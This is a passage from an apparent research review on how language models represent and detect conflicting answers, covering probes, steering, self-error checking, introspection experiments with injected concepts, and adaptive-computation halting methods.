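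The new meaning is the same word in both prompts, so its activation is more informative. When Wang took that activation from a different item, recovery fell in every case tested. The familiar answer still lost support, but the right answer lost much more, so suppressing the familiar answer is not enough if the right answer is also weakened. These interventions show that particular internal states affect the competition between the two answers, but they do not identify a signal that measures it. They also tested only words redefined as their opposites, the one kind of redefinition in which the strength of the old association did not predict interference.

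### Conflict adaptation

People usually do better on an incongruent trial if the previous one was also incongruent. Hu looked for this effect by showing models two colour words in one picture and asking for both ink colours in order. The two words had no colours in common, in ink or meaning, which rules out the simplest repetition effects that complicated the human experiments. For each layout, the first word was congruent and the second incongruent in 120 pictures, and both were incongruent in 360.

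Hu found that in 12 of 13 models, the log probability of the correct second colour was higher on average when the first word was incongruent. The exception, a model with 72 billion parameters, answered correctly in every condition, so the task was probably too easy for the effect to appear.

Hu concedes that conflict may make the task clearer. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both naming the ink and reading the word, but if the ink is blue, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink. The model could then name the second colour better by following the pattern of its first answer, without having measured any conflict. Hu's explicit instructions make this less likely but don't rule it out. A row of coloured Xs in place of the first word would be a useful control, because naming its colour would also clarify the task but involve no conflict.

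In one 4-billion-parameter model, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active when both words were incongruent than when only the second was. Setting these features to zero raised the error rate on incongruent second words from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent when the first word was congruent, and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent when it was incongruent. Performance on congruent second words hardly changed.

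The features clearly affect behaviour, but the ablation leaves their role uncertain. A model can name the ink colour of a congruent word by reading the word, so good performance on those words does not show that the model could still name ink colours. After the ablation, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests that it had partly lost the instruction. Hu also found that the features were active in many contexts and had no clear interpretation.

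The activity of Hu's features fits control better than monitoring. In people, the anterior cingulate responded more strongly to an incongruent display after a congruent one, when attention was lax and conflict was high. Hu's features were more active when both words were incongruent, although the model then made fewer errors. Adaptation does not seem to depend entirely on these features, because an incongruent first word still reduced errors after they were removed. The gap between the error rates after congruent and incongruent first words grew from 15 to 38 percentage points, although the ratio between them fell from 7 to just under 3.

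### Contradictions between documents and memory

Much of the work on conflict inside language models uses documents that contradict something the model has learned. In an early study, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao and colleagues first asked Llama 3 8B questions without a document, to find out what it remembered. They then added a passage that either supported or contradicted the remembered answer. A linear probe on the layer 14 vector at the last position before the answer distinguished the two cases with about 90 per cent accuracy.

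A second probe predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory. It improved until layer 16, and Zhao and colleagues infer that the model chooses a source after it has detected the conflict. The evidence for this is weak, because the two probes peak only two layers apart and neither shows that the model uses the information.

The probe may not have detected conflict, because the two groups contained different passages. In the main dataset, the contradictory passages were made by replacing one name with another, so the probe could have learned to recognise a name that doesn't fit the surrounding text, regardless of what the model remembered. The lack of a signal in the early layers doesn't rule this out, because attention first has to bring information about the passage to the last position. A stricter test would keep the passage the same and vary what the model has learned.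 Pham, Borkakoty and Hou varied the model's training in their experiment with invented biographies, and found the clearest sign of conflict in the entropy of late layers.

A follow-up study, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, changed internal features to make models rely more on the passage or more on memory. This is causal evidence that these features affect which source a model uses, but they may not be the features that represent a contradiction between the sources.

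If models had a general signal for conflict, a probe trained on one subject should work on another. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested this with programming tasks and questions about capital cities and Olympic winners. Probes worked very well on the kind of material they were trained on. Those trained on the factual questions mostly did poorly on code, but they transferred better in larger models, which may have something closer to a general signal. The study concludes that models do not strongly encode a general concept of knowledge conflict in a form that a linear probe can read.

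*Who is In Charge?* (2025) trained similar probes on the last token of the prompt to predict how a model would resolve conflicting instructions. All had an AUC above 0.89. For two classes, AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Like the probes for the choice between passage and memory, these predict the decision but do not measure how close the competition was.

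### Conflict during long reasoning

Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each token in a chain of thought as showing no conflict or one of three kinds of conflict: picture against text, picture against memory, or text against memory. The linear probes had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99 in three vision-language models, based on the highest-scoring token in each phrase already marked by the annotation. When scored on individual tokens, a probe missed 47 per cent of those labelled as conflict.

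A bigger problem is that the conflict labels, which GPT-5 assigned from the written reasoning, describe errors. GPT-5's instructions define a conflict between picture and memory as a claim that contradicts the picture because the model relied on what it had learned, and a conflict between text and memory as a claim that accepts a false assumption from the prompt. If the model weighed the two sources and then described the picture correctly, the claim would count as "Supported". The probe may therefore detect that the model is writing something false, even if no rival answer is active.

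The probe could also have identified the kind of conflict from the prompt's format, because Tang and colleagues used a different dataset and style of prompt for each kind. Every question that set text against memory listed false explanations and asked whether they were the reason, while the questions that set picture against memory required four steps of reasoning. When Tang and colleagues combined the probe's predictions over a whole chain, they identified text against memory correctly every time in two models, but a program that used only the prompt's format could have done the same.

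They also used the probe to influence the reasoning. Among the five most likely next tokens, they favoured those after which the probe predicted no conflict. In one model, the rate of conflict between picture and text fell from 0.10 to 0.02, but some reduction was almost guaranteed because the probe both guided the choice of tokens and measured the result. More convincingly, a separate language model that checked the claims found about 30 per cent fewer obvious errors.

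This improvement shows that the signal is useful to an outside program, but not that the model itself uses it. Adding a learned direction to the activations tests this more directly. In the same model, it reduced the rate of conflict between picture and text but increased the rates of the other two kinds. Tang and colleagues also found it easier to steer models towards the reliable source than towards the unreliable one.

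### Silent choice between two documents

A model may also receive two documents that contradict each other. *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) includes an example in which the first document gives 1996 as the release year of the first Pokémon game and the second gives 1989. A model with 0.8 billion parameters answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement, although the prompt asked it to describe any conflict.

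Assefa and Cho averaged the model's internal vectors separately for answers taken from the first and from the second document, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. At layer 13, this direction distinguished the two kinds of answer with an AUC of 0.994. In the original data, the true answer was always in the first document. The direction worked equally well when they swapped the documents, so it was not simply tracking which answer was true.

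Steering along this direction changed which document the model followed. Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5 per cent of 200 trials. Among trials with a clear choice, it followed the second document 74.7 per cent of the time when steered towards that document and 32.2 per cent when steered towards the first. Steering along a random direction had almost no effect. In another small model, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 attempts, compared with 2 for a random direction.

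The steering results are good causal evidence that the direction affects the choice, but the direction may reveal little about the competition before that choice. The signal was strongest while the model was producing the answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt. In a smaller analysis of 30 items, a preference for the first token of one answer appeared at around layer 5, whereas the activity that contributes to this direction appeared at around layer 11. Assefa and Cho therefore interpret the direction as a commitment to one source.

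They checked whether this activity was specific to contradictions. The neurons that contribute to the direction responded more strongly to two contradictory documents than to a single document, two identical ones, or a document and its paraphrase. The difference remained on questions that the model could not answer without documents. The number of documents therefore can't explain the result, and memory probably can't either. But contradictory documents contain a mismatch in the text and also give the model two answers to choose between, so the stronger response could reflect the mismatch, the choice or both.

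*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) found that, in 16 models, a linear probe on a single layer could distinguish sufficient, insufficient and contradictory documents before the answer began, with up to 91 per cent accuracy. The probe separates contradiction from missing information, which entropy can't do. Despite this signal, the models answered confidently when the documents contradicted each other. A careful reader could sort the prompts the same way without seeing inside the model, so the probe may only detect a property of the documents.

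Choosing a document and mentioning the contradiction also appear to be partly separate processes. When Assefa and Cho asked their main model to point out any conflict, it did so in 35.3 per cent of 1,500 responses. The direction that best predicted whether it would do so was at layer 17, before the response began, and its signal was weaker than the one for the choice of document. Steering along this second direction made the model acknowledge the conflict on 29 of 109 questions where the request had failed. Adding another direction, meant to stop the model from settling on one document, raised this to 46.

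*Solving versus Verifying* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing and answering in tax problems. Four accurate models withheld an answer on only 0 to 15 per cent of problems that contained a contradiction. They usually gave the answer that would have been right without the contradictory statement. When asked to check the input instead, the same models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions. This does not show whether they had detected the contradictions while calculating the tax.

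## Whether a model can read its own conflict

Researchers can use probes to find signs of a contradiction in a model's activations, but the model itself may have no way of using those signs. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a model's own reports. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. The text gave no clue, so the model could only find the answer in its own internal state. They repeated the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

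After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model identified it 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the probe's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 99.1 per cent, but the model's had risen to 89.6 per cent. Even on a network with random weights, a probe scored 37.2 per cent. Attention carries traces of a disturbance to later positions whether or not the network can use them.

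### Privileged access and second-order signals

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model reads its own state. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. If a prompt named Sydney as Australia's capital, a model would not meet this condition if it reported a conflict between Sydney and Canberra based on the prompt alone.

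The other condition is second-order computation, which means the report has to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Using internal states isn't enough, because every layer of a transformer does that. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review, but this isn't introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could be accurate, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would only be responding to a threshold, without any representation about that state.

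*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses a related distinction, taken from research on human confidence, that explains how a system could find fault with its own answer. In a first-order system, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. Suppose a model is shown the word RED printed in blue, gives "red" a probability of 0.55 and "blue" 0.45, and always picks the more probable answer. If its confidence is that same probability, its confidence in "red" can be low, but it can't indicate that "blue" would have been better, because the model would then have picked "blue". With ten candidates at about 10 per cent each, the low confidence could indicate that the chosen answer is probably wrong, but the model would have no better one to offer.

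To reject its own top answer in favour of another, a system needs a signal that can differ from the one it used to choose the answer. Further processing after the response might provide that signal. In simulations by Botvinick and colleagues, the network detects a mistake because the correct response becomes active after the wrong one has been selected. Kumaran and colleagues propose that a language model does something closer to recognition. It might judge a finished answer by a different process from the one that produced it, just as people sometimes can't recall a name but know that the one they came up with is wrong.

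They call any such evaluation second-order. Singh and colleagues use the term only when the signal also represents something about the model's own processing. A model could meet the weaker standard by judging its own answer as it would judge anyone else's.

### Checking an answer after giving it

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, for an evaluative signal using 7,227 trivia questions. The model first answered each question and stated its confidence. In a new prompt, the researchers gave it the question and its own answer and asked it to judge whether the answer was correct. It then answered again. The model always chose its most probable tokens, so random sampling could not explain a better second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent.

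The researchers recorded the residual stream vector at the line break just after the answer. These models cannot attend to later text, so the vector can reflect the question and the complete answer but not the later request to check that answer. If the vector contains an evaluation of the answer, the model made it before reaching the request.

They then measured how well various scores predict the model's verdict, using the AUC introduced earlier (also called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a random accepted answer has a higher score than a random rejected one, so 0.5 is again chance.

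The log probability that the model gave its answer predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding the model's stated confidence raised this to 0.832. The best combination of the model's outputs and the answer's actual correctness reached 0.908, and a linear probe on the line break at layer 30 reached 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, log probability did no better than chance (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737 and the probe 0.958. The verdict evidently depends on more than the probabilities that produced the answer, as a second-order account predicts.

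The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts what the model will say, not whether the answer is right. The model's verdicts were lenient. It accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. A high AUROC is compatible with this leniency because it depends only on how a score ranks the answers, not on where the model draws the line between yes and no. Stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.74, so the model had some information about its errors, but it rarely used that information to reject an answer.

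To test whether the vector at the line break affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer in the prompt with meaningless average vectors. They measured error detection with d′, which is 0 if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. In this set of 1,000 questions, the replacement reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it at the line break in layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Probes could also predict the verdict at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect.

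Removing only the activation at the line break had no effect either. Removing the activation at the answer's last token destroyed error detection in the early and middle layers, and at layer 27 removing both activations did more damage than removing the last-token activation alone (d′ of 0.31 against 0.82). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two positions carry the evaluation redundantly. The activation at the line break is enough to support a verdict but isn't necessary. The restored vector might also carry the answer itself, which later layers could then evaluate from scratch.

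This is good evidence of a signal that can disagree with the model's answer, but weaker evidence of privileged access. The model detected its own mistakes less well (d′ = 1.67) than wrong answers supplied by the researchers, whether those were plausible (d′ = 2.57) or unrelated (d′ = 5.08). The check therefore works on any answer in the prompt and needs no information about how the model arrived at it. A different model that read the same question and answer might do just as well.

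The study also measures error detection rather than conflict, because a model can reject an answer without representing an alternative. Its closest evidence on conflict comes from 856 wrong answers that the model changed, about a third of them to the right answer. None of the model's outputs predicted which changes would be correct, but the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.614, and 0.774 in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The activation may therefore carry some information about whether a better answer is available, although 0.614 is not far above chance.

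### Reporting which belief is stronger

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* provides the most direct test of conflict. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues give a model a prompt containing a false statement that contradicts its memory. A typical prompt claims that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it answers. In this study, a "belief" is an internal representation of one of the two candidate answers, here Paris or New York, whether or not the model treats that answer as true.

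To measure how strongly each belief is present, the researchers take an internal vector from the reasoning and insert it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, the vector encoded Paris. They insert each vector at several layers. The score ψ is 1 if the candidate's name appears in any of the resulting texts and 0 if it does not. The belief dominance of candidate b is the average

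BD(b) = (1/NL) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(i, l, b)

over N token positions and L layers. With 100 positions and 20 layers there are 2,000 vectors, and if 900 of them produce "Paris", its belief dominance is 0.45. In practice, the average includes only positions where at least one of the candidates appeared.

This measure predicted the model's final answer in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 73.6 per cent for the logit lens. In 64 per cent of the cases where the model resisted the false claim, it also detected that the false answer had been strongly encoded during the reasoning, even though that answer left no trace in the final scores.

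The researchers then tested whether a model could report its own belief dominance. They sorted the values into low, middle and high, and showed the model 30 prompts with their labels, which they described only as a score of "the activation of your brain". The model then had to label new prompts, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Singh and colleagues replied by training probes on only the embeddings of two names, which are the vectors that represent the names before the first layer. These probes had no access to the model's internal state or the whole prompt. One version used the subject and the false answer (for example, France and Rome), and the other used the true and false answers.

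| Belief to report | Model's own accuracy | Better of the two probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, remembered answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama, suggested answer | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, remembered answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, suggested answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The probes matched or beat the models in every case, though they were given no information about who made the claim or even that there was a claim. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are, since models recall facts about familiar things better. If so, a model could have learned from the 30 examples that prompts about famous places get high scores.

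The comparison is uneven, because the probes learned from a training half of 450 prompts, reduced somewhat to balance the labels, while the models had only 30 examples. It shows that the task can be done from the input, but not that the models did it that way. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report two results that a shortcut based on the prompt doesn't easily explain. On 356 prompts where belief dominance differed between Llama and Gemma, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. When the researchers injected a representation of the false answer into Gemma without changing the text, the share of prompts on which it reported high dominance for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent. Injecting the false answer moved the average label by 0.52, while injecting an unrelated belief of the same size moved it by only 0.09.

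The injection is the strongest evidence that the reports depend on internal states. Singh and colleagues accept that it shows a causal effect, but not that the model has access to its belief as a belief. If the model works out the label from its representations of the two names, changing one of them will change the label too. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concede that ordinary processing of the injected content could explain the shift, and that only an analysis of the mechanism could show a separate second-order process. A model's advantage in predicting its own labels is also ambiguous, because each model encodes names in its own way, and its labels may be easier to predict from that encoding.

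### From belief strength to conflict

Reporting the strength of one belief is not the same as detecting that two beliefs compete. For conflict, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use a separate score. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the shares of layers that encode each answer at some position, the conflict there is

c = φ₁φ₂(1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

This measure multiplies the activations of the two answers, as Botvinick and colleagues do, and then multiplies the result by a factor that is larger when the activations are closer together. Two activations of 0.6 give 0.36, while activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.018.

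Some prompts told the model whether to trust the user or its own knowledge in case of conflict. The researchers compared the 100 cases with the highest conflict scores with the 100 lowest. When Llama was told to trust the user, it gave the user's false answer in 39 per cent of low-conflict cases and 53 per cent of high-conflict ones. When it was told to trust itself, it gave that answer in 11 per cent of low-conflict cases and 7 per cent of high-conflict ones. Llama therefore followed the instruction more often when conflict was higher, as one would expect if it detected conflicts and applied the instruction when it did.

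Competition between the answers, with no monitoring, could explain the rise from 39 to 53 per cent. If high conflict means a close contest, the answers should move towards an even split. But the fall from 11 to 7 per cent moves away from an even split. This makes it the more telling result, though it consists of four answers out of a hundred. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern, rising from 28 to 41 per cent under one instruction and falling from 35 to 30 per cent under the other. In Llama, the difference between the two instructions was statistically significant (p = 0.039) and became clearer when the researchers used only questions that fell into the same conflict group under both.

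Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also increased the conflict directly. In cases where the model had originally given the true answer, they injected representations of both answers throughout the reasoning, without changing its text. The model's answer flipped in 10.3 per cent of cases when the instruction favoured the flip, and in 1.4 per cent when the instruction opposed it. They argue that the injection alone can't explain the difference, because it was the same under both instructions.

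However, when the model rejected the user's false answer despite being told to trust the user, the instruction still favoured that answer, so any small disturbance might have been enough to flip the model's response. Injecting random noise of the same size under both instructions would test this. If noise also flipped more answers when the instruction favoured the flip, the original result would be weak evidence that the model can detect conflict.

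A model might also report conflict in its written reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model wrote when a document contradicted its memory. Texts that led to opposite decisions were 96 per cent as similar to each other as texts that led to the same decision. The model's expressed confidence did give a weak but real indication of its decision.

### Noticing an injected concept

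Natural conflicts usually leave clues in the prompt, which experimenters can avoid by planting a state that the prompt doesn't mention. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the vector about two thirds of the way through the network, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

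Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly on about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it didn't infer the injection from its own text. The same vectors did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them on only 9 of 100 trials.

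Another of Lindsey's experiments, which is closer to error monitoring, inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before it. The model seems to have compared the word with an earlier internal state, which would be a way to detect a mismatch between what it was about to say and what appeared.

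Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and is not inferred from the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state rather than translate the state directly into words. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence that reports meet this last requirement.

Critics have mostly disputed what the model detects. Hahami and colleagues found that injections can bias a model towards saying yes, so later researchers, including Rubin and colleagues, ask the model where the injection is instead. Lederman and Mahowald argued that models notice that something has happened but can't reliably identify the injected concept. Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect the intervention itself or only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, the two always occur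 together.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials where the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations untouched. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had behaved much like Claude on ordinary and injected trials, but they often called these new trials injections too. When the researchers added a third answer choice for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

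This result weakens the claim that the models recognise injections as injections. Singh and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the models lack introspection, because a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. But the objection matters for conflict, because holding two incompatible answers is an unusual state. A model that detected only that a state was unusual might respond to a contradiction and a misspelt word in the same way, and would then spend extra computation on many inputs that were odd but easy.

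Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found even less evidence of introspection. Eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters had to say whether something had altered their computation. Their answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones at about chance level (AUROC of about 0.5007). In two of the models, probes on the same activations detected the interventions with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. A model trained specifically for the task succeeded almost perfectly, so the test could detect the ability. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence separated real from sham interventions with an AUROC of 0.647. Like the trivia study, this suggests that some information affects a model's confidence without changing its answer.

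### How the reports arise

By autumn 2026, researchers had begun to study how models produce correct reports. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. They correctly answered "none" on 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection. Accuracy was below chance when the injected vectors were random but the same size, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the models' success.

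The models seem to perform this task in two parts. Each attention block has many heads, which gather information from earlier positions in different ways. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, influences whether the model reports a position. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. To test this, the researchers set the gate heads' outputs to those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs to those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router's position on 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's on 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models mostly stopped reporting positions, even if the router heads still carried the location.

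This may be the strongest answer to the objection that the reports are a reflex. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the model doesn't simply translate the injected vector into an answer. The gate may also explain Ferrara's result, since a location can be present in a model while another component prevents the model from reporting it. However, the two studies used different tasks, and Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had scored well in a preliminary round.

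A sceptic could reply that a simple detector may also have two parts. Rubin and colleagues showed that even random networks contain recoverable information about where an injection occurred, so a model could learn to report the location without any general ability to inspect its own processing. Their finished model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when the injection came at the first layer, but 37.7 per cent when it came six layers later. This drop may mean that the model learned only a narrow skill, or that the later injection leaves information that is harder to use.

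Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked instead for a mechanism shared by a decision and the report about it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences over five attributes, but never trained it to describe those preferences. At an early stage, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was already 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

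The researchers used the early and late versions to build 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. They then estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Both tasks depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, while in the others reporting depended most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49.

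A shared mechanism is evidence that the report depends on what drives the choice. The report still might not be second-order, since the model could use one stored preference for both the report and the choice. The preferences also come from training and persist, whereas conflict arises and fades within a single question. But the method would suit a study of conflict, because it compares the causes of a report with the causes of a decision and doesn't rely on the wording of either.

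### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

Both sides accept that a model's reports can depend on its internal states, but they disagree about whether those reports require a separate representation of the state. To test this for conflict, researchers can keep the text fixed, change how the model represents the two answers internally, and ask it to rate how strongly they compete. Because the text stays the same, someone who sees only the text could not predict the resulting changes in the rating, so the test meets the requirement of privileged access. Three accounts lead to different predictions about the rating.

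| Change inside the model | Model reads its answer's probability | Model detects anything unusual | Model monitors conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the losing answer | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Weaken both answers equally | Rises | May rise | Falls |
| Add an unrelated concept, leaving both answers as strong as before | No change | Rises | No change |
| Alter the suspected monitoring signal, leaving both answers alone | No change | Changes | Changes |

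The experiment in the first row is the easiest to do and the closest to the existing ones, but it can't separate the accounts. The second can, because two weak answers leave a model unsure without much conflict. The third applies the objection by Singh and colleagues. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses several controls of this kind, including random directions and a check for a bias towards answering yes, to test whether vision-language models can tell what they saw from what researchers injected.

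The last row is the test, described earlier, for a separate conflict signal. Researchers would first have to find that signal, perhaps by searching for attention heads as Zou and colleagues did. If the rating changes only when the answers change, the first-order account is enough to explain it without a separate monitor.

Singh and colleagues add that a signal should generalise as widely as the concept it is supposed to represent. If a signal found with questions about capital cities represents conflict in general, it should also respond to the word RED in blue ink and to conflicting instructions. Existing probes mostly transferred poorly from factual questions to code, though they transferred better in larger models, so the experiment would be most informative if run on models of different sizes.

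## Networks that decide how long to compute

A model could respond to conflict without being able to report it. Some neural networks contain a small component that computes a number from the internal state after each round of computation, and this number determines whether the network runs another round. If the number depended on how strongly two answers competed, the network would be monitoring conflict and acting on it while answering a single question.

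### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added such a component to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next. These networks normally update their state once per item, but Graves let them update it several times. After each update, a halting unit turns the state into a score between 0 and 1. The unit uses the same formula as the simplest probe, but its weights are trained with the rest of the network. The network adds up the scores and moves to the next item once the total reaches 0.99.

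Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops at the third step. The final output is the average of the three outputs, weighted by the first two scores, 0.3 and 0.5, and the remainder, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The network averages its states in the same way before it reads the next item. The ponder cost is the number of steps plus the remainder, here 3.2.

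Training minimises the prediction error plus the ponder cost multiplied by τ, a time penalty that the designer chooses. Suppose training raises the first score from 0.3 to 0.35. The remainder falls to 0.15 and the ponder cost to 3.15, while some weight moves from the third output to the first. This change lowers the sum being minimised if the first output was nearly as good as the third. If the early scores keep rising, their total eventually reaches 0.99 at the second step, and the network stops there without taking a third. Training therefore pushes the scores towards stopping when later steps improve the prediction too little to offset the added penalty, and no part of the procedure measures conflict.

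Graves tested the method on artificial problems. In one, a network had to say whether a set of up to 64 bits contained an odd number of ones. Without extra steps, it was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a low enough time penalty, the error fell below 5 per cent, and the more successful networks took more steps when there were more bits. On a sorting task, the error fell from about 12 to 6 per cent, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. The number of steps did not always match the difficulty of the input. On a logic task, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, the easiest input. Graves also found the results quite sensitive to the time penalty, τ.

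When the task was to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, extra steps hardly improved accuracy. The network took more steps at spaces, and more still at commas and full stops. Its predictions for random ID numbers had high entropy, so a rule based on uncertainty would have used extra steps there, but the network did not. Extra computation does not help predict random digits, so training did not reward it.

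*PonderNet* (2021) redefines the halting score as the probability of stopping at a step, given that the network has reached that step. The scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 then give probabilities of 0.3 for stopping at the first step, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 at the second and 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14 at the third, which leaves 0.21 for later steps. In training, PonderNet averages the steps' losses, which measure how bad each prediction was, rather than their outputs. When Graves had earlier tried a similar probability rule with averaged outputs, the networks avoided the penalty by putting most of the stopping probability on the first step, continuing anyway, and making the last output so large that it dominated the average. Inflating an output should not help when each step's prediction has its own loss.

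### Early exit and routing

A designer can also make an ordinary transformer stop early by converting an intermediate layer's vector into a prediction and skipping the remaining layers when that prediction looks good enough. CALM (Schuster et al., 2022) does this separately for each token. To decide when to stop, it can use the model's confidence in its most likely token, the similarity between successive layers' vectors, or a trained classifier. For the first two, the designer picks the signal by hand and only has to find a threshold.

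*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compares a simple confidence threshold with trained gates of the PonderNet type. The small models in the study ran the same four layers up to six times to solve arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. With the better kind of gate, models needed 2.8 loops on average to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and none reached 98. Models trained without a gate, with a fixed weight on each loop's prediction, needed only 1.4 loops on average for 95 per cent and about 1.6 for 99 if they stopped once the leading answer was far enough ahead. Using the same depth for every problem took 2.5 loops for 95 per cent and 3.5 for 99.

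Joint training, rather than the stopping signal itself, apparently held the gates back. When Popescu and colleagues froze the models and trained new gates on them, the gates worked well on models that had learned with fixed loss weights but didn't improve the others. During joint training, a gate also determines how much each loop's prediction counts towards the loss, and this seems to produce worse intermediate states. Running time falls less than the number of loops does. One model needed only 1.26 of its six loops with no loss of accuracy, a reduction of 79 per cent, but its running time fell by 26 per cent.

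In Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues proposed in 2024, a small trained router at some layers gives each token a score. The highest-scoring tokens go through the layer and the rest skip it. The designer fixes how many go through, so a layer that accepts 128 of 1,024 tokens does the same amount of computation whether the text is simple or full of contradictions. The router can move computation from one token to another but can't increase the total for a hard question. Mixture-of-Recursions, a method from 2025, uses routers to set how many times each token goes through a shared block of layers.

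### Looped language models

The largest tests of built-in stopping rules use looped language models. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro family, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and up to four loops. A gate produces a stopping probability after each loop, as in PonderNet, and the model stops when the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. If the gate produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 after the first three loops, the cumulative probability is 0.3, 0.65 and 0.79, so a threshold of 0.6 would stop the model after two loops.

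Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the model, then froze the model and trained the gate again on a more specific target. They measured how much each loop had reduced the loss and called this improvement I, counting it as zero if the loss rose. The gate then learned to match the continuation probability

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(I − 0.005)))

A loop that lowers the loss by 0.1 has a target of 0.99, which means the model should almost certainly continue. The target is close to the value of computation, since another loop is worth running only if it brings enough improvement. The right token isn't available when the model is in use, so the gate has to predict the improvement from the internal state. Oddly, the formula still gives a target of 0.44 to a loop that brings no improvement, so the gate never learns to stop with much certainty.

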